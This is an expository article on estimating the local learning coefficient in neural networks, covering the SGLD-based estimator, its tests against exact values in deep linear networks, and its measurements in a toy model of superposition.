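# Empirical measurements of the local learning coefficient in trained networks

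## What is the local learning coefficient and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the region around a trained neural network in the space of its possible weights. A network with d weights, or parameters, is a point in a d-dimensional space, and its loss is the average error that training reduces. Near a good solution, other settings of the weights usually do almost as well. The LLC measures how fast the volume of these settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls towards the minimum. When the LLC is low, many nearby settings are almost as good, so the weights don't need to be specified as exactly. Researchers commonly take this as a sign of a simple solution.

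The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed in the 2000s for models in which different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Watanabe's original learning coefficient describes a model's best parameters overall, its global minima, which are rarely accessible in practice, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023; published at AISTATS in 2025) adapted the definition to the neighbourhood of a single parameter and gave a sampling method for estimating it in networks with millions of weights. Most later measurements use this estimator or a close variant.

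### Volume scaling

Let L(w) be the population loss, meaning the expected loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, and let w* be a local minimum of it. Inside a small ball around w*, take all the parameters whose loss lies within a tolerance ε of L(w*), and write V(ε) for the volume they fill. The LLC, λ(w*), is the exponent in the law

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ(w*), as ε → 0.

In general, V(ε) also has a factor of (−log ε)^(m−1), where m is a whole number called the local multiplicity. In simple cases m = 1, and halving the tolerance ε then divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when ε halves.

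For example, when the loss is L = w₁² + w₂², the parameters with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region looks like a cross. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the loss is below ε when |w₁|w₂² < √ε. If |w₂| is smaller than ε^(1/4), every w₁ in the square qualifies, which gives a strip of area 4ε^(1/4). Outside the strip, the permitted range of w₁ narrows as √ε/w₂², and integrating over it adds 4ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The total area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of about 0.0003, while the cross covers 0.76 of the square's area of 4. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 shrinks the disc's area by the same factor but only roughly halves the cross's area.

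The disc is the typical case in classical statistics. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The low-loss region of a regular model with d parameters is an ellipsoid whose axes all scale as √ε, so its volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) describes this as a count in which each independent quadratic direction contributes ½. A direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing, and a direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power contributes ¼.

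Neural networks have an LLC below d/2 because they have many directions of the last two kinds. The smallest example is a linear network with two weights in a row, which multiplies its input by w₁w₂. If the correct multiplier is 1, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 minimizes the loss, and these pairs form a curve. The loss is constant along the curve and grows quadratically away from it, so λ is ½, whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1. The freedom to change parameters with little or no effect on the loss is called degeneracy, and more of it means a lower LLC.

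The LLC does not measure the curvature of a basin. The loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has λ = 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, whether the basin is steep or shallow. Flatness measures usually rely on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives the regular volume formula, V(ε) ∝ |det H|^(−1/2) ε^(d/2), which breaks down at a degenerate minimum because the determinant is zero there. The losses w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin, yet their LLCs are ½ and ¼. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC also stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Many Hessian-based measures, by contrast, change when one rescales a network's weights without altering what it computes.

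The general procedure for computing λ exactly is resolution of singularities, a construction from algebraic geometry that is intractable for most networks. Even for three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds and notes that exact values generally need a separate analysis for each model. Researchers therefore look for ways to estimate λ.

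### The free energy and the preference for a low λ

Bayesian learning does not settle on one parameter. It spreads probability over all of them, in a posterior distribution that weights each parameter by how well it fits the n training examples. The local free energy of a neighbourhood of w* is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the neighbourhood receives, before normalization, so the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For large n, and under technical conditions, it has the form

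F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n,

where L_n is the average loss on the training examples. Between two minima with equal training loss, the one with the lower λ therefore wins, because it has more low-loss volume around it. When the losses differ, the two terms compete. Suppose that one minimum has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 10. With 1,000 examples its better fit is worth 10 units of free energy and its extra complexity costs 69, so the posterior favours the other minimum. The fit term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only as log n, and a little above 9,000 examples the preference flips.

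This argument is about Bayesian learning, but in practice networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows a single path through parameter space toward lower loss. Lau and colleagues suspect that a similar bias holds for SGD, but they say the role of the LLC is rigorously established only in the Bayesian case.

They also warn against reading "simple" too broadly. The LLC measures how much information it takes to hold a particular model at a particular parameter, which need not match how simple the learned function is in any absolute sense. Their example is a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and the squared error nearby grows only as w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. At w = 1 it computes f₁, and the error nearby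 grows quadratically, so λ is ½. The model thus has a lower LLC at the more complicated function. They admit that the example is contrived and think the two notions may be closer together in real networks.

### The estimator

Rearranging the free energy formula gives λ ≈ (F_n − nL_n(w*)) / log n. The trouble is F_n, which is an integral over a neighbourhood in perhaps millions of dimensions. A result of Watanabe's from 2013 offers a way round it. Multiply the loss in the posterior by a factor β, the inverse temperature, and set β = 1/log n. The average of nL_n(w) over this softened distribution then agrees with the free energy in its leading terms. An average is something a sampler can approximate, and substituting it for F_n gives the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

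λ̂(w*) = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n.

The term L_n(w*) is the loss of the trained network itself. E[L_n(w)] is the average loss of randomly perturbed copies of it, drawn from a distribution proportional to

exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

The first part of the exponent gives more weight to copies with low loss. The second keeps the copies close to w*, and a larger localization strength γ keeps them closer. The difference in the brackets is the average rise in loss caused by perturbing the weights, and multiplying it by nβ puts it on the scale of λ. With 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an average rise in loss of 0.1 would give a λ̂ of about 460.

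The volume exponent λ can be estimated from an average loss. Let K be the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). If the volume with excess loss below K grows as K^λ, the density of volume at K is proportional to K^(λ−1). The sampler weights this density by exp(−nβK), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying that mean by nβ gives λ. In a degenerate landscape, more of the nearby parameters have low loss, so the average excess is small.

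### One sampling run

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It resembles ordinary SGD but adds random noise and a pull towards the starting point.

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record the loss there, L_n(w*).
2. Draw a minibatch of m training examples and compute the loss and its gradient at the current weights w.
3. Change the weights by (η/2)[ −nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w) ] plus Gaussian noise of variance η in every coordinate. Here η is the step size and L_m is the minibatch loss. The gradient moves the weights downhill, the γ term draws them back towards w*, and the noise makes them wander.
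4. Repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps and keep the minibatch loss from each.
5. Discard the early part of the run, the burn-in, during which the loss is still climbing from its starting value to a steady level.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Researchers often run several such chains from the same w* and average the results. They use the minibatch losses instead of the loss on the full training set because SGLD has to compute them anyway, so a step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD.

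The estimate depends on the choice of η, γ, m, the number of steps and the burn-in. Lau and colleagues set the step size η using a diagnostic from a related sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed step according to its numerical error. They calculate the probability that each step would have been accepted and tune η until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. When runs go wrong, they recommend setting γ between 1 and 10. Hoogland and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that keeps chains from moving to better optima nearby. They also use the same random seed at every checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training), which smooths the curve of λ̂ over time.

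They also depart from the theoretical temperature. When n is large, the factor n/log n requires tiny steps and long chains, so they replace it with m/log m, where m is the minibatch size. For their language model, with minibatches of 100, that makes nβ about 22. With a training set of a million examples, the standard factor would be about 72,000. The table compares their choices with those Lau and colleagues made when they varied the learning rate of an image classifier.

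| Setting | Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 image classifier | Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 |
| Localization strength γ | 1 | 100 |
| Minibatch size m | 2,048 | 100 |
| Steps per chain | 3,000 | 200 |
| Factor nβ | n/log n | m/log m |

### The coefficient and the reported number

The theoretical λ(w*) depends only on the model, the data distribution and the point w*, not on these settings. It is a limit as ε goes to zero, taken at a local minimum of the population loss. Published plots show λ̂, which differs from λ(w*) in several ways.

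There are open questions about the sampling even when w* is a minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland restate Watanabe's theorem that the estimator is unbiased in the limit of infinite n, but the theorem assumes perfect sampling from a bounded neighbourhood, and a Gaussian pull has no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator still gives the LLC under suitable conditions on γ, and leave the proof to future work. There is also no theorem guaranteeing that SGLD samples correctly here, because the known convergence results assume limits on how fast the gradient grows, which degenerate landscapes tend to violate. The support for the method is therefore mostly empirical, starting with deep linear networks, where the true values are known from theory.

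The estimate departs further from the theory when w* is not a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training and acknowledge that their checkpoints typically are not local minima of the population loss. They get stable estimates if γ is large enough, but call the theoretical explanation an open problem. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, analyzes the extreme case of a linear loss with gradient g. The sampler moves downhill until the pull toward w* stops it, the average loss is lower than at the start, and the formula returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. This value is negative and depends on γ, whereas a true LLC is always positive. Cai therefore treats the value at such a checkpoint as a response measured at a finite scale and reserves the term LLC for the stationary case. A real checkpoint can combine slope and curvature,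 so the slope may have affected λ̂ even when λ̂ is positive.

For these reasons, most authors compare estimates with one another rather than reading them as absolute values. Lau and colleagues say that they cannot calibrate their estimates for the image classifier, because the true LLC is unknown, and that the useful information comes from comparing models with a shared context. Within each set of experiments, they fix the sampler's settings and vary one thing about the training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) likewise treats λ̂ as valid for ranking critical points by degeneracy and describes the correct value as hard to obtain. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say that they cannot vouch for the values they estimate in transformers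 but have "reason to believe" that the order is right. This remains a belief because the true order in transformers is also unknown.

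## Are the estimates right in deep linear networks, where the answer is known?

A deep linear network (DLN) multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear step between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of weights give the same product, so its loss landscape is degenerate. DLNs are the closest models to modern neural networks for which theory gives an exact learning coefficient. Researchers can therefore compare the sampler's estimate for a DLN with the exact value.

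The first version of the estimator, from 2023, had been shown to recover the true value only in toy models with two parameters. In networks of about two million parameters, repeated runs agreed with one another, but this does not show that the value is right. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, carried out the first large comparison with known values for deep linear networks, which come from a formula that Miki Aoyagi published in 2024. Lau and colleagues included the same tests in the later version of their paper.

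### Aoyagi's formula

The formula gives the learning coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among the global minima of the population loss. Suppose a DLN has weight matrices W₁ to W_N and layer widths H₀ (the inputs) to H_N (the outputs). The data come from a target matrix of rank r, so its outputs vary in r independent directions. Let Δ_j = H_j − r be the surplus width of layer j.

Very wide layers do not affect the answer, so the formula uses only a set Σ of the narrower ones. Let ℓ be the number of layers in Σ minus one, and let S be the sum of their Δ. The set Σ has to meet three conditions:

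- Every Δ in Σ is smaller than every Δ outside it.
- S is at least ℓ times the largest Δ in Σ.
- S is less than ℓ times the smallest Δ outside Σ.

If all the layers have the same width, Σ contains all of them and the conditions about other layers drop out. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the Δ in Σ. The formula, which Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates in an equivalent form, is then

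λ = [r(H₀ + H_N) − r²]/2 + [a(ℓ − a) + S²]/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

with a = S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1),

where ⌈S/ℓ⌉ means S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number. The first term is half the number of free parameters in a matrix of rank r. The other terms count the constraints that hold the rest of the product at zero. The number a handles rounding, and a(ℓ − a) vanishes whenever ℓ divides S exactly.

For example, a network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs has two 3 × 3 matrices, so it has 18 parameters. A regular model of that size would have λ = d/2 = 9. All three layers belong to Σ, so ℓ = 2.

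| Target rank r | Each Δ | S | a | First term | Other terms | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

For rank 0, for instance, the other terms are (1 + 81)/8 − 27/4 = 3.5.

We can get the bottom row without the formula by counting directions. When the target has rank 3, all nine entries of the product W₂W₁ have to match it, and each contributes ½ to the learning coefficient, for a total of 4.5. The remaining nine directions contribute nothing, because multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged.

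In the top row, the minima no longer all have the same LLC. The target is the zero matrix, so every pair with W₂W₁ = 0 is a global minimum. If W₁ = 0 and W₂ is invertible, any change to the nine entries of W₁ changes the product, so the LLC is 9/2, or 4.5. If W₁ has rank 1 and W₂ has rank 2, keeping W₁ at rank 1 takes four constraints and making W₂ send its output to zero takes three more, so the LLC is 7/2, or 3.5. The formula returns 3.5 because it gives the lowest LLC among the minima. This complicates testing a local estimator, because the sampler may start at a minimum with a higher LLC.

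### The test on random networks

Furman and Lau generated random DLNs in six batches, ranging from about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. For each network, they chose the number of layers and their widths at random and drew every weight from a standard normal distribution. They then reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank with 50% probability. The resulting weights served as the true parameter w*. For training data, they drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's outputs as labels, without noise. The loss at w* is therefore exactly zero, so the sampler cannot reach a point with lower loss.

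| Approximate parameters | Layers | Widths | Step size η | SGLD steps | Training examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 93 |
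| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1 million | 54 |

Every run used minibatches of 500 and a localization strength of γ = 1. Furman and Lau discarded the first 90% of each chain as burn-in and averaged the loss over the last 10%. They tuned the sampler once per batch of networks and used the same settings for the whole batch.

They report that the estimates match the formula across all six sizes. "Accurate" here means that the points lie close to the diagonal in a plot of λ̂ against λ. They also plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size but give no averages in the text, so there is no overall error rate that a reader could apply to another network.

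In practice nobody knows w*, so researchers have to estimate the LLC wherever training ended. Furman and Lau therefore repeated the comparison at points found by 50,000 steps of SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9. These points only approximately minimize the population loss. The estimate also uses the training data twice, to find the point and to sample around it, which Lau and colleagues had considered a possible source of bias. Furman and Lau report no adverse effect, again based on a plot of the estimates against the formula.

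The plots leave out the chains that diverged. The number of runs falls to 93 and then 54 in the two largest batches because of both limited compute and divergence, and neither paper separates the two causes. The accuracy claim therefore applies only to the runs that finished. Some of those may also have had a poor step size, since the networks in a batch differ in shape but shared one step size. Furman and Lau checked this with the acceptance diagnostic and found a tail of runs with low acceptance probabilities, which they take as a sign that the estimates may be poor.

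Because the correct value was known, the researchers could also see which way bad settings bias the estimate. If the step size is too small, the chain does not reach its steady loss in time and λ̂ comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push λ̂ too high or make the chain diverge. Even a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can mean a significant underestimate. The researchers base their advice for other networks on these results.

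Another problem, as in the 3 × 3 example, is that the formula gives the lowest LLC among the global minima, whereas the sampler measured the LLC at one randomly generated minimum. Lau and colleagues did not expect the two to differ much in DLNs, but said they were not certain. If N matrices of size H × H have to multiply to zero, the lowest LLC is about H²(N + 1)/(4N), but a minimum with W₁ = 0 and all the other matrices invertible has an LLC of H²/2, which is a third higher for two matrices and approaches double as the network gets deeper. The random rank cuts can produce such minima, though not necessarily often. The close match in the plots suggests that most of the sampled minima had an LLC near the lowest value, but a sampler that underestimated a higher LLC could produce the same match.

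### Two checks on small ReLU networks

The DLN test cannot show which part of the method causes an error. One possible cause is SGLD's use of minibatches, so Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), the sampler behind the acceptance diagnostic. MALA computes every gradient on the full dataset and actually carries out the rejections, so a long enough run samples the intended distribution exactly.

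Furman and Lau used a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, about 800 weights in total. ReLUs are units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. They generated the labels from a random setting of the weights and started both samplers at that setting, with the same step size of 10⁻⁵. They varied the number of training examples from 100 to 100,000 and kept the SGLD minibatch at 32. The two estimates agreed at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster, especially on the larger datasets.

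So minibatches seem to do little harm, at least in a network this small. The comparison does not show that either sampler estimated the LLC correctly, because nobody knows the LLC of this network. Both samplers also use the same estimator and starting point, so a flaw in the estimator or a chain that was too short could affect both results equally.

Their other check concerns a symmetry of ReLU networks. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by a positive number α and multiplying the next layer's weights by α doesn't change the network's output. This rescaling doesn't change the LLC either, but it might change the estimate, because the sampler's pull towards w* depends on the ordinary distance between weights, which varies with α.

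Furman and Lau varied α over eight orders of magnitude in small ReLU networks, and λ̂ stayed constant within statistical error. They had to modify SGLD to get this result, because rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, and plain SGLD would then need an impractically small step everywhere. They added a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size, and set it by hand from the known value of α. In a trained network the right scales aren't known in advance, so the sampler would have to estimate them as it runs. The result therefore shows that a well-preconditioned sampler can produce estimates that don't change under rescaling, but it provides little evidence about plain SGLD, which most of the early measurements used.

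### A network that learns one rank at a time

Most researchers use λ̂ to track a network during training, and Furman and Lau also tried this in DLNs. When a DLN starts with very small weights, gradient descent tends to pass close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Jacot and colleagues described this saddle-to-saddle pattern in 2021. At each saddle, the network computes a matrix of higher rank than at the previous one. The loss stays almost flat near a saddle and drops when the network leaves it.

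Furman and Lau trained DLNs with five inputs and five outputs to reproduce a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, using 10,000 noise-free examples. They tried several depths and hidden widths, and set the variance of the starting weights to the hidden width to the power −1.5.

Checkpoints on such a path are not minima, so Furman and Lau replaced the labels at each one with the network's own current outputs. The checkpoint then fits its labels perfectly and is a global minimum of the new loss. The estimate describes how many nearby weights compute nearly the same function as the current network, whether or not that function performs the task well.

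λ̂ rose in steps as the training loss fell in steps. Each time the network moved to a new saddle, the estimate picked up the change quickly. Furman and Lau note that λ̂ is not needed for this in a DLN, because the training loss and other simple measures show the same transitions.

The steps may not be changes in λ itself. With five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers wider than 10, Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 12.5 for every target rank from 0 to 5, so it predicts no steps in a network that wide. It does predict a rise in a narrower network, for example from 9.5 at rank 0 to 12.5 at rank 5 with two matrices and a hidden width of 5.

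The short chains are a likely reason λ̂ could rise when λ does not. Each estimate used only 100 SGLD steps with a step size of 10⁻⁶, so the noise moves a typical weight by only about 0.01. Near the first saddle, all the weights are small and changes of that size barely affect the product of the matrices, so the sampled loss and λ̂ both stay close to zero. Once the network has learned a direction, some of its weights are large, and the same changes affect the output much more. The experiment is good evidence that λ̂ changes when a DLN gains a rank, but weak evidence that its values are correct during training.

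### Exact local values and better samplers

Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) later removed the mismatch between the global formula and the local estimate in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, by analyzing the set of all weights that give a DLN the same product. Their results make it possible to compute the LLC at any global minimum from the ranks of the matrices and of the products of neighbouring matrices. In the 3 × 3 example, the ranks of W₁ and W₂ were enough to distinguish an LLC of 3.5 from one of 4.5.

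Hitchcock and Hoogland turned this into a benchmark for samplers in 2025. They point out that the earlier test compared λ̂ only with a lower bound on the true LLC. Their own DLNs have layers of equal width and come with the exact value for the point where the sampler starts. They use two kinds of minimum:

- **Special minima** are the most degenerate ones, so Aoyagi's formula gives their LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated them in four sizes, from about 100,000 to about 100 million parameters.
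- **Generic minima** can be any of the global minima and are less degenerate on average. Computing their LLC means solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 parameters.

Each network starts as matrices of zeros and ones with controlled ranks. Random invertible matrices then mix the coordinates of each layer, which makes the weights look more realistic without changing the LLC.

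They tested five samplers, running one chain per network. Plain SGLD uses the same step size for every weight. RMSPropSGLD adapts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, which automatically produces the kind of preconditioner that Furman and Lau had set by hand. AdamSGLD also adapts its step sizes, but is modelled on the Adam optimizer. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum to the weight updates.

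RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD recovered the known values best. All five samplers could reach an average relative error near zero at some step size, but these two did so over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less for a given average error. A significant share of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. This makes the missing runs in the earlier test harder to dismiss, although the two studies used different networks and settings.

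Hitchcock and Hoogland also counted how often a pair of estimates had the same order as the true LLCs, since most studies rely on that order being correct. The two adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes. However, the networks within a size class differ a lot in width and depth, so the true values in many pairs are far apart. Such pairs are easier to order than two checkpoints of the same network.

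They recommend RMSPropSGLD over AdamSGLD because its failures are easy to see. When the step size is too large, the sampled loss spikes and the estimates jump to values orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without these signs. They saw a similar advantage over plain SGLD in single attention heads of a small language model, where they could check only whether the estimates were stable and consistent.

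The errors also depended on how degenerate the minimum was. All the samplers gave more variable estimates at special minima. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at special minima but was accurate at generic ones, whereas the adaptive samplers overestimated it at generic minima. Either bias can exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate points. Using the same sampler and settings to compare two networks does not necessarily cancel the error, because the error can change with the LLC itself.

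### From linear to nonlinear networks

Even perfectly accurate estimates on DLNs would leave some kinds of degeneracy untested. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result of Lehalleur and Rimányi that the LLC of a DLN always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of minima. In general, this value is only an upper bound on the LLC. For the loss w⁴, the bound is ½ but the LLC is ¼. A nonlinear network may have many minima whose LLC falls below the bound.

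The data in these tests were also unusually convenient because the network could reproduce its targets exactly, which automatically satisfies one of the main technical conditions of singular learning theory. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data.

Furman and Lau claim accuracy only for deep linear networks of these sizes with well-tuned settings. They say that no one will be able to tell whether the estimates are accurate for nonlinear networks until mathematicians can derive many more true values.

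## What do the estimates show in toy models of superposition?

Deep linear networks have known LLCs, but they lack the nonlinearity of ordinary networks. The toy model of superposition is nonlinear and still small enough for researchers to write down its loss exactly. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues published the main study of its LLC, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, in 2023. They found that the loss falls in steps during training while λ̂ rises in steps, and asked whether Bayesian theory explains these steps.

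### The model and its polygons

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It works when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. The stored features overlap and interfere, and a nonlinear unit filters out the interference.

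The toy model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, six inputs pass through two hidden dimensions:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one feature. In every example exactly one feature is active, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the average squared distance between input and output.

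When feature i is active, output j receives the feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of arrows i and j. If the arrows are at least 90° apart, this product is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly, but the model does not represent the other two. A fifth arrow puts neighbours less than 90° apart, so they interfere. Longer arrows and negative biases remove much of this interference. The best regular pentagon has arrows of length 1.17 and biases of −0.28.

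Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons of this kind are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training slows down. They listed 18 families of them for six inputs. They don't claim the list is complete, but they think it includes the important critical points with low loss.

The catalogue has one hexagon, two kinds of pentagon and 15 kinds of square, which differ in how they treat the features that they do not represent:

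- **Constant guess (+).** A feature without an arrow can have a bias of 1/12. The model then always outputs 1/12 for it, which is the feature's average value.
- **Switched-off corner (−).** A corner of the square can have a bias so negative that its output is always zero, so the model loses that feature too.

The label 4⁺⁺⁻ means a square with two constant guesses and one switched-off corner. Each lost feature adds 1/18 to the loss and each guess subtracts 1/144. With three lost features and two guesses, the loss of 4⁺⁺⁻ is 3/18 − 2/144, or about 0.153.

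### The LLC of each arrangement

For the pentagons and the hexagon, the exact LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss. In the hexagon this is the only free direction, so the loss rises in 17 of the 18 directions and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. The plain pentagon has three more free directions, because the sixth bias can take any sufficiently negative value and the sixth arrow can be any short vector, so λ = 14/2 = 7. If the model instead outputs a nonzero constant for the sixth feature, that feature's bias must be 1/12 and its arrow must have zero length, so λ is again 8.5.

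| Arrangement | Loss | Exact λ | λ̂ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 5 | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with a guess, 5⁺ | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon, 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high, and the value for 5⁺ is above the theoretical maximum of d/2, which is 9 here. These errors are within about one standard deviation across chains, but they are large compared with some of the differences between arrangements.

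The squares are harder to analyze because the loss has no single second derivative there. In a version with four inputs, the calculated LLC of the plain square is 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on which side one approaches it from. Chen and colleagues give no exact values for squares with six inputs, so the next table contains only estimates.

| Corners switched off | Loss with no guesses | λ̂, no guesses | λ̂, one guess | λ̂, two guesses |
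|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 0.111 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The true LLC can be worked out for one entry, the one with all four corners off and no guesses. There the model outputs zero for every input, and small enough changes to the weights don't alter this. The loss is therefore constant near that point, so the true LLC is 0, which matches the estimate.

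If we sort all 18 arrangements from highest to lowest loss, λ̂ rises at 15 of the 17 steps, and the two exceptions are well within the noise. A higher LLC in this toy model largely means that it represents more features, because each arrow or guess fixes parameters that were free before.

The sampler's settings may exaggerate the trend. At the squares with high loss, the sampler tended to move to an arrangement with lower loss, so Chen and colleagues tuned the step size by hand. It ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the squares with all corners off to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the pentagons and the hexagon. Over a run of 10,000 steps, noise alone would move a weight by about 0.07 at the smallest step size and 0.7 at the largest. The tests on linear networks showed that too small a step gives too low an estimate, and here the lowest estimates came from the smallest steps. Still, λ̂ also rises among most of the arrangements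 that shared a step size, and the exact values at both ends of the range support the trend.

Chen and colleagues also dropped any chain that spent more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. This keeps the sampler near the arrangement being measured, but it can raise λ̂ by removing low losses from the average.

### Transitions as the dataset grows

In a Bayesian phase transition, most of the posterior probability moves from one region of parameter space to another as the number of examples n grows. This happens because the free energy trades off loss against LLC. Chen and colleagues write the free energy of a region as nL + λ log n + c, where L is the region's loss, λ is its LLC, and c is a constant for that region.

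The constant c matters at these sample sizes. Chen and colleagues assume that it comes mainly from the prior, the distribution over parameters before any data. They use a standard normal prior, which gives small weights higher probability, so c is half the sum of the squared weights and biases. It is about 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon, which has longer arrows.

Compared with the pentagon, the hexagon has a loss lower by 0.02055, an LLC higher by 1.5 and a constant higher by 2.75. The posterior switches to the hexagon when

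0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75.

| n | Gain from better fit | Cost of complexity and prior | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.2 | 11.3 | Pentagon |
| 601 | 12.35 | 12.35 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 13.1 | Hexagon |

Without the constant, the crossing would be at about 445.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with a standard Markov chain method. For each n, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each, then sorted the samples by the number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. They also found the predicted transition from a square to a pentagon with five inputs.

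The free energy formula is an approximation for large n, so such close agreement at a few hundred examples is encouraging. A companion post, *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, warns against taking the figure of 601 too literally. Below about 400 examples the samples spread out and became hard to classify, and at 4,000 the chains got stuck near their starting points.

The paper's formulas are also inconsistent, since the likelihood has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error but the loss in the calculation does not. Including the factor would put the predicted crossing at about 1,317. The companion post defines the posterior without the factor, and the observed crossing suggests that the sampler left it out too.

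This experiment shows that the LLC can help predict which solution a Bayesian learner prefers in a nonlinear network. It tests the theory with exact LLCs for the two main arrangements, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of λ̂.

### Transitions during training

In a dynamical phase transition, SGD leaves the neighbourhood of one critical point and settles near another while the dataset stays the same. The loss curve has plateaus separated by sudden drops, as in deep linear networks.

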